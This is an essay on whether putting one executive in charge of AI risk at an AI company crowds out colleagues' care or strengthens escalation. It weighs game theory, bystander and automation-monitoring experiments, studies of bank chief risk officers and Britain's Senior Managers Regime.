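# Putting one executive in charge of AI risk: does it strengthen or weaken safety diligence?

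## What a designated risk owner is, and how the post can change other people's care

A designated risk owner is one named person who answers for a category of risk across a whole company. Banks have chief risk officers, shipping companies name someone ashore to look after safety on their vessels, and many large firms have a head of computer security. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also have to decide who is responsible for newer dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control. They can put one executive in charge, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI with its head of preparedness, or spread the duty across research teams, committees and the board.

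Most AI companies have spread responsibility for risk or left it vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Eight of the twelve scored zero on having an executive risk officer. G42 did best on a different criterion, with a governance board of four senior staff. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto at most companies. Their scores measure what companies wrote down, and practice may be better or worse. Industry guidance leans towards spreading the work. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends defined roles for boards, senior managers, auditors and testers,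 among others, and separate management for development and testing.

People who favour a single owner worry that nobody will perform a duty that everybody shares. Opponents worry that the hundreds of other employees may come to feel that catastrophic risk is now somebody else's job.

### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about wording, because "responsible for safety" can mean at least four things. The first is doing the safety work, which includes running tests, reading the results and fixing the problems they reveal. The second is having to explain to the board, a regulator or the public what the company did and why. The third is stop authority, the power to halt or delay a product, a voyage, a trade or a training run. The fourth is legal liability, which means a court or regulator can punish the person.

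Different people often answer for a risk, do the safety work and have the authority to stop a release. A researcher who tests a model for knowledge of pathogens may have no say over its release, while a chief executive usually has stop authority but does none of the testing. An executive can also answer to the board for a risk without having the power to delay a launch, which is probably the worst combination for that executive. A designated owner answers for the risk by definition, but whether the owner also has staff, stop authority or personal liability varies from post to post. The post's effect on other people's care is likely to vary with these differences.

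### The three lines model

Companies usually divide these duties using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) publishes the standard version. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product, and they manage the risks that come with it. In an AI company, these are the research and product teams. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and answers to the board. It stays out of management decisions so that it can judge them.

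A chief risk officer normally heads the second line. The IIA allows such an officer to report directly to the board, but it holds that first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk and that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. On paper, then, appointing a chief risk officer relieves no one else of their responsibilities, though busy engineers may see it differently.

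Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could adopt the model. He would give ultimate first-line responsibility to the executive who runs research or product development, and he advises against splitting it between two or more executives because that can dilute it. That executive would own the risk, while the chief risk officer would be the single point of accountability for the process of managing it. Schuett wants to prevent the common problem of two teams each assuming that the other is handling a risk.

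Critics of the model doubt that it closes the gap. Schuett cites complaints that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is" and that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, yet Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

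### Three possible effects

Naming a risk owner could make colleagues less vigilant because someone else now has the responsibility, an effect called crowding out. If this happens, reports and objections from outside the owner's team should drop after the appointment while the number of hazards stays the same. Incident reviews should also reveal that employees noticed something odd but assumed the owner knew. A good owner might also reduce reports by removing hazards, so a researcher would need a separate count of hazards to interpret the drop.

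The risk owner could also become a scapegoat, punished for a failure that others caused or could have prevented. A sign of this would be that the owner loses their job or faces prosecution while the people who overruled them or withheld information carry on as before. Well before any accident, an owner who expects to be blamed has reason to write defensive memos and to prefer not to know about problems, and colleagues have reason to make sure the owner has signed off.

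The hopeful possibility is that a designated risk owner strengthens escalation, which means passing a warning up to someone with the power to act on it. If so, warnings should reach a decision-maker faster, and more of them should lead to a delay or a changed product. The number of reports might well rise because staff know where to send them, and an outsider could mistake that rise for worsening safety.

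All three could happen in the same company. Colleagues could look less hard for problems, pass on more of the ones they do notice, and see the owner blamed when one is missed.

### The volunteer's dilemma

A simple model underlies both crowding out and escalation. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which everyone in a group benefits if any one of them acts, but anyone who acts benefits less than those who don't. The paper links this game to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when many share a duty.

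Suppose N people all see the same hazard. If at least one of them acts, everyone gains b, but each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time and cannot consult one another. Each person is better off acting if nobody else does, and better off doing nothing if somebody else acts.

Since the people are alike, the natural solution is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each stays passive with the same probability q and nobody gains by changing. Acting yields b − c for certain. Staying passive yields b unless all N − 1 others also stay passive, so it is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. A person is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, and that requires q^(N−1) = c/b. The probability that all N stay passive is then q^N, or:

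(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the cost is one fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), two people each act 80% of the time, and nobody acts 4% of the time. With ten people, each acts about 16% of the time, and nobody acts about 17% of the time. Adding more people pushes this failure rate towards 20%.

Real groups seem to do better than the theory predicts. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments on the game show that each person volunteers less as the group grows, but researchers typically haven't found that the group as a whole lets the hazard pass more often. The evidence therefore supports the theory's prediction about individuals better than its prediction about groups.

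Naming one person removes the uncertainty. If the other nine expect the owner to act, they are better off doing nothing. The owner knows this and, since b is larger than c, does best to act. The chance of failure drops from 17% to zero. Nobody is worse off, because the owner gets b − c, the average payoff everyone had before, and the other nine get the full b.

This is a strong argument for an owner, but it depends on the owner seeing the hazard. The nine colleagues have stopped acting, which does no harm in the game. But suppose the owner misses the hazard with probability f, and the colleagues know f but cannot tell whether the owner has missed it. A colleague who expects the others to do nothing gains by stepping in only if f × b exceeds c, which here means the owner misses more than 20% of hazards. With any better owner, it is an equilibrium for all nine to do nothing. An owner who misses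 19% would then leave the company slightly worse off than ten equals with no owner.

The post can also change c, the personal cost of acting. For an owner who must delay a launch that the chief executive badly wants, c may exceed b, which leaves the owner no reason to act even after seeing the hazard. For colleagues, c can fall, since telling a named person is easier than trying to stop a launch oneself. If c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the failure rate for ten equals falls from 17% to under 4%.

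### An illustrative example with detection

Diekmann's players have all seen the hazard already, but in a company somebody has to notice it first. A second calculation, with invented numbers, includes that step. Suppose ten employees each catch 30% of hazards, independently of one another. Together they miss 0.7^10, or 2.8%. The company then appoints an owner who catches 80%, and the employees relax until each catches only 10%. The owner and employees together now miss 0.2 × 0.9^10, or 7.0%, so detection is worse even though the owner is very capable. With these figures, appointing the owner improves detection only if each employee still catches more than about 18%.

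But someone still has to act on a hazard after it is noticed. Suppose that somebody acts on half of noticed hazards when there is no owner, and on 90% when there is one.

| Arrangement | Hazards nobody notices | Chance of action once noticed | Hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten watchers at 30%, no owner | 2.8% | 50% | 49% |
| Owner at 80%, watchers still at 30% | 0.6% | 90% | 89% |
| Owner at 80%, watchers slip to 10% | 7.0% | 90% | 84% |
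| Owner sees only what watchers report, watchers at 10% | 34.9% | 90% | 59% |

Despite the slippage, the share of hazards stopped rises from 49% to 84%. In the third row, the owner would improve protection if the chance of action were above about 52%, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the owner gets warnings acted on. An owner who answers for the risk but cannot stop anything might leave that chance at 50%, and the company would then be slightly less protected than without the post. A real company should probably worry most about the last row, because many executives learn of hazards only from the people below them. Such an owner needs to get action on about 75% of warnings just to match the protection the company would have without an owner.

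All of this assumes that people miss hazards independently, and they seldom do. Ten employees who read the same test results will all miss whatever the test cannot detect. If the test cannot detect one hazard in ten, ten watchers who each catch 30% of the others will together miss about 12.5% of all hazards instead of 2.8%. If each watcher's rate then drops to 10% because there is an owner, the share missed still falls to 8.3% when the owner has a separate source of information and catches 80% of all hazards, but it rises to 16.3% when the owner relies on the same test. The independence assumption also leaves out hazards that two people can spot only by combining what each has noticed.

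In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, because one fault can defeat them all, guards shirk when others are on duty, and managers who feel protected take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three mechanisms. Sagan also made a rough calculation for shirking. If each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

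### What happens in the laboratory

The 30% and the 10% above are guesses. Psychologists have measured something close to the slippage between them, though never in an AI company.

In the classic study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané seated 72 students alone in separate rooms with intercoms and played each one a recording of a fellow participant who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that nobody else could hear it, and others that one or four more people could. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes in. That fell to 62% among students who believed one other person could hear, and 31% among those who believed four others could.

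The victim's chance of getting help differs from each listener's chance of helping, because any one of the listeners might respond. Darley and Latané gave the chance that at least one of n people responds as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance for each. Their percentages give 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five, which are nearly the same. But help came later in the large group. After 45 seconds, a lone listener had helped in about half the cases, while the calculated chance that anyone in a group of five had helped was still zero.

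One small variation is closer to the case of a designated owner. Five students heard that the other listener was a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, about as quickly as others in groups of that size, so having somebody better qualified present did not make them hold back. But the sample was tiny, and nobody had told the students that handling the emergency was the other listener's job.

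Later work confirmed the basic effect and found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognise faster, and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, 50% of lone participants went to help when a slight man turned violent towards a woman, compared with 6% of those with company. When the man was large and menacing, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystander Effect* (2019) describes a study of street-camera footage from several countries in which big crowds also looked more helpful than the older experiments implied.

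A seizure is a one-off emergency, but most safety work in a company is closer to routine checking of a system that nearly always works. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 participants, nearly all students, a simulated chemical plant to run for 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to check an automated controller's readings against the raw data 144 times. Half of them believed that a partner was checking the same readings and that only the team's result would count. They made 85 full checks on average, compared with 112 for people working alone.

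The two partners together covered 125 readings, which was more than the lone workers covered, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. If both had kept up the solo pace and skipped readings independently, they should have covered about 137. By that estimate, slacking cancelled about half of what the second person should have added. During the session, the lone workers also began checking slightly more and the paired workers slightly less, so the gap between them widened.

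Other experiments from the group suggest a remedy, which is to tell people they will get feedback on their individual performance. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, ran a similar task with 46 people and found that paired participants who were told this slacked less. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two further experiments. People who shared the task and expected only a team score detected 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as if they were alone, and adding a second person improved the team's performance.

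*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that most resembles working behind a competent risk owner. In it, 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked, correctly in about 95% of cases. The robot missed five defects near the end. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups searched nearly the whole surface of every board, so an audit that counted completed checks would not have revealed a problem. The students who worked after the robot apparently paid less attention to what they saw.

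How far these findings apply to a company is uncertain. The participants were mostly students doing an unfamiliar task for under an hour, with no career at stake and, in most of the studies, no way to talk to each other. Darley and Latané said that their set-up was unlike emergencies in which bystanders can interact. Colleagues know one another and can ask whether anyone has reported the problem, and both should weaken the effect. Other differences could strengthen it. Participants know that someone is watching them, which makes slacking hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and the Berlin researchers told Robohub that they expect larger losses in long routine shifts with little feedback. They want field tests with skilled workers. A worrying number in a table of test results is also a less obvious danger than a large, violent man, so the extra helpfulness that Fischer and colleagues found in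 plainly dangerous situations may not appear.

The larger gap is that none of these experiments put a named person in charge of a group of watchers and then counted what the watchers missed. They compared people working alone with people sharing a task as equals or following another checker. The feedback result is still the most useful in practice for a company that appoints an owner. If it holds outside the laboratory, how much colleagues reduce their effort will depend a good deal on whether anyone can still tell who checked what.

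## Chief risk officers in banks

Nearly every large American bank now has a chief risk officer (CRO), but banks appointed them at different times and gave them very different amounts of power. This variation comes close to an experiment that AI laboratories have not run. Researchers have used public filings to compare the results, and they disagree. One team found that banks with a CRO held more of the riskiest derivatives. Another found that banks with strong risk functions did better in the 2008 financial crisis. A third found no reliable change in risk when regulators required banks to appoint a CRO.

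### Why banks created the post

A CRO looks at risk across the whole bank, because a danger can seem small in each division and still be large in total. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) quote Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, complaining that senior managers at some firms had not realised how exposed their firms were to subprime mortgages. Besides the mortgages on their own books, these firms had exposures through off-balance-sheet vehicles, trading partners and complex securities.

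Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions" or "business partners". A compliance champion builds the models and controls that regulators want to see, while a business partner helps other executives decide which risks are worth taking. The same person can do both jobs, but they conflict when a risky trade looks profitable.

The sociologist Kim Pernell thinks the second job gradually took over. In her account, published by the University of Toronto, risk managers gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. They won it back by presenting themselves as experts in making money from risk. After Enron and other scandals, Congress passed laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and many banks responded by promoting their risk experts to executive rank,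 which let chief executives show that they took risk seriously.

The dates only partly fit that story. Ellul and Yerramilli, who define the post broadly, found a CRO at 40% of the large banks in their sample in 1994 and at all of them by 2008. Their measure of the strength of banks' risk management rose fastest in 2000, two years before Sarbanes-Oxley. They suggest that banks were reacting to the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and to a 1999 law that loosened restrictions on their business. The motive matters because if a bank hires a CRO when it is about to take more risk, and for that reason, the CRO will appear to have caused the increase.

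### Banks with a CRO held riskier derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010 to find out why banks bought so many new and untested ones just when regulators were trying to rein in the banks. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a currency, a share price or the chance that a borrower defaults.

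Banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, according to the University of Toronto account. These contracts carry the risk that the other party may fail to pay, or that the bank may be unable to sell at the price it expected. Banks with a CRO were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. This weakens the innocent explanation that banks with CROs were simply expanding all their trading, because they would then probably have held more futures and forwards too.

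The researchers propose two mechanisms. The first is the CROs' own agenda of maximising risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken to earn it. Someone with that aim would see a large safety margin as wasteful. Pernell told Newswise that CROs cut into the financial cushions that banks kept as a margin for error, and promoted derivatives as tools for raising risk to the edge of the allowable limits. On this account, the CROs may have been diligent in pursuing a different goal from the one regulators had in mind.

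Pernell, Jung and Dobbin call the second mechanism "organizational licensing". It is a version of moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to allow themselves something worse. The researchers suggest that trading-desk managers did less to police their own risky behaviour once the bank had appointed a CRO. Pernell argues that the new post signalled to everyone else that somebody was already handling risk. This crowding out is the closest parallel in the banking literature to the worry about putting one executive in charge of AI risk.

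The data provide more direct evidence for the first mechanism than for the second. They show which contracts a bank favoured, and the preference for new derivatives over old ones is consistent with the CROs' agenda. But relaxed traders chasing profit might have favoured the same contracts. Licensing remains an inference because records of holdings don't show how carefully managers watched trading desks before and after a CRO was appointed. To test it, researchers would need something like the number of breaches that desks reported themselves, or the positions that traders cut without being told to.

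Many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis, yet they got into much less trouble with derivatives. This is a problem for any strong version of the licensing theory, in which merely having a CRO makes colleagues careless. Pernell wonders whether Canadian CROs had a different professional agenda, or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. In either case, the effect of the post would depend on who fills it and who supervises them.

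People in the industry have long suspected that colleagues relax when a chief risk officer (CRO) is in charge of risk. *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer*, an opinion piece in American Banker, warns that giving a CRO full responsibility for risk is likely to produce "a false sense of security". In a letter quoted by Governance Intelligence, Warren Buffett told his shareholders that "a CEO must not delegate risk control" and that any trouble at Berkshire Hathaway would be his own fault. These are informed opinions, but neither provides the missing measurement of whether colleagues relax.

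### Banks with stronger risk functions did better in the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the risk function had at 72 large listed banks, which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007. They used the banks' annual filings to build a risk management index from six features, four about the CRO and two about the board committee that oversees risk.

| Feature | What counts | Average, 1995–2010 |
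|---|---|---|
| CRO present | Somebody is responsible for risk across the whole bank | 80.6% of bank-years |
| CRO executive | The CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% of bank-years |
| CRO top five | The CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% of bank-years |
| CRO centrality | The CRO's pay, without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| Committee experience | At least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% of bank-years |
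| Active committee | The committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% of bank-years |

They combined the six features using principal component analysis, which weights them so that a single number captures as much of their variation as possible. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide which feature matters most. But the method gives more weight to features that tend to occur together, and these may not be the ones that prevent losses.

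The pay measure is also less precise than it looks. Companies must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a CRO outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth. If a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay when they could find it. They argue that these choices make a link between the index and lower risk harder to find, and their results became stronger when they instead scored banks without a CRO as zero.

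The study's main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the statistical model. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on its worst days, so this would bring the fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%, which is a useful reduction but not enough to protect a bank against a crisis.

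Cautious banks might both hire strong risk managers and take fewer risks, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of lasting cultural differences between banks. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The researchers then compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any fixed trait, and still found that a higher index went with lower tail risk.

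A bank's attitude to risk can also change, leading it to tighten controls and sell risky assets at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrument, a variable that should affect the risk function and affect later losses only through it. They predicted each bank's index from the average increase at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, and found that the predicted part of the index was linked to lower risk. The method works only if similar-sized banks had nothing else in common that affected their later risk, which is hard to guarantee. Ellul and Yerramilli say only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result.

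It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the CRO. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the CRO's pay. Lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with the committee's quality. Over the longer period, neither measure had a significant link to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. The study is therefore better evidence for a strong system of oversight than for a powerful individual within it.

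### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin compared banks that had a CRO with banks that did not. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one, so their crisis results mostly compare stronger risk management arrangements with weaker ones. Both studies could be right if banks become more careless when the CRO has little more than a title, and less careless when the CRO is well supported.

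The studies also measured different outcomes. Pernell and her colleagues counted derivatives, which a bank can use to reduce risk or to gamble, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at losses to shareholders. Where the two studies overlap, the evidence is weak in both directions. Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant link between a bank's index before the crisis and its derivatives trading during it. Banks with lower index scores seemed at first to hold more of the riskier mortgage securities, but that link was no longer significant after a fuller adjustment for size.

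Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions the following year. Derivatives may therefore have led banks to appoint CROs, the reverse of Pernell's account. Growth in holdings after an appointment doesn't show which caused the other, because a bank planning to expand might hire its risk manager first.

Pernell argues that banks gave CROs "a lot more power" by making them executives and that this was part of the problem, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli count executive rank as a strength. Their index measures the CRO's rank and pay but not the CRO's aims, so a powerful CRO who wants to take as much risk as permitted would score as highly as one who wants to avoid disaster.

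### What happened when regulators required a CRO

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 helped researchers avoid some of these problems. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of the board. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act also required banks with at least $50 billion to have a CRO who has experience in assessing a bank's risks and reports directly to both the chief executive and the committee. Many banks already complied, but some acted only because they had to. Those banks' own appetite for risk is less likely to explain why they appointed a CRO.

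Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used a method known as difference-in-differences. They compared banks that had to change with banks that already met the requirement:

effect = (change in risk at banks that had to change) − (change in risk at banks that already complied)

Subtracting the second change is meant to remove whatever affected all banks, such as the economic recovery and the other parts of Dodd-Frank. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts.

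Fourteen banks had to create a risk committee, while 38 already had one. The difference in risk between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. Only four banks had to appoint a CRO, while 19 already had one. Risk at those four, measured by the daily volatility of their shares, rose relative to the others by 0.4 percentage points, or 23% of the typical bank's level. That result was statistically significant, but not when the team left out 2008 and 2009.

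A hypothetical example shows why two years can matter so much. Suppose volatility falls from 3.5% to 1.7% at banks that already had a CRO, and from 3.1% to 1.7% at banks that had to appoint one. Both groups become safer and end at the same level of volatility. Yet the formula gives an increase of 0.4 points, because the second group started at a lower level. Something like this probably happened. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a CRO or committee, and then fell further.

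The team also tried regression discontinuity, which compares banks just below a legal threshold with banks just above it. The idea is that a bank with $9 billion in assets is much like one with $11 billion, except that only the larger one must have a committee. They compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and again found no significant effect of committees on risk. They could not do the same for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

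The journal version of the study, published in 2024, extended the data to 2018 and used five measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, the team's 2023 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises the results of 120 statistical tests. The required committee or CRO was linked to significantly lower risk in 3% of tests and significantly higher risk in 14%, with no significant effect in the other 83%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, which is roughly the share of favourable results. Unfavourable results were more common than chance would predict, but the tests reuse many of the same banks, so they are not 120 independent pieces of evidence.

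These results are a good reason to doubt that requiring a CRO makes a bank much safer, but they are weaker evidence that CROs are useless. Four banks are far too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and those four may have been the least willing to give a CRO any influence. The team counted anyone with "risk" in an executive title as a CRO, because biographies did not show whether the person had the right expertise or reported directly to the chief executive and the committee. They also acknowledge that their study cannot show whether a bank that voluntarily sets up a risk committee becomes safer.

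Reporting lines may well matter. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a similar result for mortgages from a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, who found that fewer borrowers defaulted at lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay. Neither finding comes from an experiment, but both suggest that the CRO's standing in the company matters more than the title.

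### Committees that banks chose for themselves

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why compulsory oversight might achieve little. Banks that created a risk committee only because Dodd-Frank required it did not become less risky. Banks that had created one voluntarily before the Act had lower risk, especially when its members had more expertise.

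The details are more mixed. Banks that set up a committee voluntarily had smaller falls on the worst trading days but higher volatility overall. Committees with more expert members were associated with fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken. Among large banks during the crisis, those that already had a committee did no better than those without one. The banks that set up committees voluntarily also expected to benefit from them, since large and complex banks were the most likely to do so. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect the banks rather than their committees.

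A board committee for risk raises the same question as a single executive, which is whether everyone else becomes less careful. Stulz and colleagues list as a drawback that directors who are not on the committee may disengage. They weigh this against the benefit of having specialists examine measurements that a full board has neither the time nor the training to check. If a bank's full board already understands its risks, adding a committee may do more harm than good.

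The team also interviewed the chairs of risk committees at 14 banks. The chairs described active monitoring and frequent conversations with the CRO that did not go through the chief executive, which is the kind of direct route that escalation needs. But they also said that regulatory business took up about half of their meeting time, leaving less for problems that no rule yet covered. Because the chairs were describing their own work, they may have portrayed it too favorably.

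Stulz and colleagues also point out that a bank with better oversight may reasonably decide to take more risk, because it trusts its ability to manage it. This complicates the interpretation of all of these studies. Bank investors can accept the added risk if they earn enough in return. It is much more worrying when the public would bear the loss, as when a large bank collapses or somebody misuses a dangerous AI model.

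### JPMorgan, MF Global and Silicon Valley Bank

Individual failures can reveal details that a count of job titles misses, though they cannot measure the average effect of a CRO. JPMorgan Chase lost $6 billion in 2012 through a flawed trading strategy run from its London office. The bank had both a risk committee and a CRO at the time, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out, but they did not prevent the loss.

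Under its chief executive, Jon Corzine, the American brokerage MF Global built up a very large position in the government bonds of troubled European countries. Its CRO, Michael Roseman, objected as the position grew, and the firm replaced him in early 2011. It went bankrupt that October.

One CRO followed another at MF Global, so a study that recorded only whether the post existed would show nothing unusual. Yet everyone who watched the episode may have learned that objecting was risky. Roseman objected to the trades but could not stop them, and his successor had every reason to think harder before objecting. Colleagues who might have raised their own doubts had also seen what happened to the person whose job was to raise them.

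Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had no CRO for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive, although it had $212 billion in assets, more than four times the size at which the Dodd-Frank rules first required one. Rising interest rates were reducing the value of its investments, and an unusually high share of its deposits was uninsured. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank failed.

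The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's failure on more than the vacant chief risk officer post. The first finding of its review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, was that the bank's board and management failed to manage their risks. The review also found that Federal Reserve supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about the ones they identified. A board that leaves the post empty while interest rates climb might also have ignored the person in it, so the vacancy could be a symptom of the bank's carelessness as much as a cause of its failure.

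An empty post may still be worse than never having created one, because colleagues who have learned to leave risk to the owner may not become watchful again when the owner leaves. In the earlier illustrative example, ten watchers with nobody in charge stopped 49% of hazards. If having an owner had reduced the share each watcher catches from 30% to 10%, the ten would together notice 65% of hazards after the owner left. If somebody acted on only half of those, the company would stop 33%. No one has measured whether this happened at Silicon Valley Bank, but the possibility is a good reason to name a deputy before the owner leaves.

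### Why assigning responsibility worked for diversity

In 2006, eleven years before the CRO study, Frank Dobbin published what looks like the opposite result with Alexandra Kalev and Erin Kelly. They used data from 1971 to 2002 on 708 private-sector workplaces in the United States to find out which corporate diversity measures led to more white women, black women and black men in management. Training managers and rating them on diversity had the least effect, while mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. Making somebody responsible for diversity produced the broadest gains, and the other measures worked better at companies that had done so.

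In Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study, the "somebody" category covered several arrangements, including written plans with goals, committees and full-time diversity staff. The study is therefore good evidence for assigning a duty clearly, but only partial evidence for assigning it to one person.

The most obvious difference from banking is that a company can count its managers every year, and the person responsible has to explain why if the numbers do not change. A CRO mainly tries to prevent events that may happen once in a decade or two. Until one happens, a reckless bank can report results as good as a careful bank's, or even better. The laboratory studies of shared monitoring also suggest that feedback matters, since people slacked less when they expected it on their own performance.

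Diversity staff also probably had less existing effort to crowd out than chief risk officers did. Before a company appointed diversity staff, few of its managers would have thought that changing the make-up of management was their job, so the appointment could hardly make them do less of it. Bank trading desks, however, were already supposed to watch their own risks.

Another difference between the two jobs is that a CRO who does the job well will sometimes have to stop a trade on which a colleague's bonus depends, and will be tempted to become a business partner who finds a way to approve it. Diversity staff may meet resistance, but they seldom have to stop such a trade. This may be why the CROs in Pernell's study drifted from limiting risk towards making money from it, while diversity staff had no comparable reason to abandon their goal.

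An AI company resembles a bank on most of these points. Disasters are rare, delays are expensive, and many of its researchers already worry about safety without being told to. Its risk owner would need something to measure in years when nothing goes wrong, such as how many warnings changed a release.

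## Britain's Senior Managers Regime for banks

The Dodd-Frank rules made large American banks appoint one chief risk officer. Since 2016, British law has made every bank name the person who answers for each of its important duties, from finance and technology to the treatment of whistleblowers. Responsibility is therefore divided among many people, and regulators can fine any of them who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Bankers overwhelmingly say that this has improved behaviour, but nobody seems to have tested the claim independently.

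### Why Parliament wanted names

*Changing banking for good* (2013), a report by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, examined the culture of British banks after the financial crisis and the LIBOR scandal, in which traders manipulated a benchmark interest rate. It concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures on their watch by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". These two excuses covered almost every case, because a banker could plead ignorance of a warning that never reached them and say the whole committee was responsible if the warning had gone to one.

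The Commission wanted regulators to concentrate on individuals because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", but it did not want to weaken boards or prevent executives from delegating. It objected to what bankers said after a failure, whereas crowding out is about how carefully people check for problems beforehand. The two are connected if people are more careful when they expect to explain themselves later, as the laboratory participants were when they expected feedback on their own performance.

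### How the regime assigns duties

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the regime's main parts.

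The regime requires a regulator's approval before anyone can permanently take one of a bank's top jobs, called senior management functions. These include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the directors who chair the board and its audit, risk and pay committees. Some duties come with the job. For example, the head of finance is always responsible for the bank's financial resources. Regulators also keep a list of "prescribed responsibilities", such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, which the bank must divide among its senior managers.

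Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for. The bank also draws up a responsibilities map, which shows how the whole firm divides these duties and who reports to whom. After a failure, a regulator can look up who was responsible for the area involved, which makes it harder for managers to shift the blame to a committee.

Senior managers also find it harder to plead ignorance, because they must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make sure it follows the rules. They can delegate work but must take reasonable steps when they do so. A failure is not in itself a breach, so an owner who looked hard and missed the problem should be safe. An owner who never asked may still be held responsible, which weakens the incentive to avoid learning about problems.

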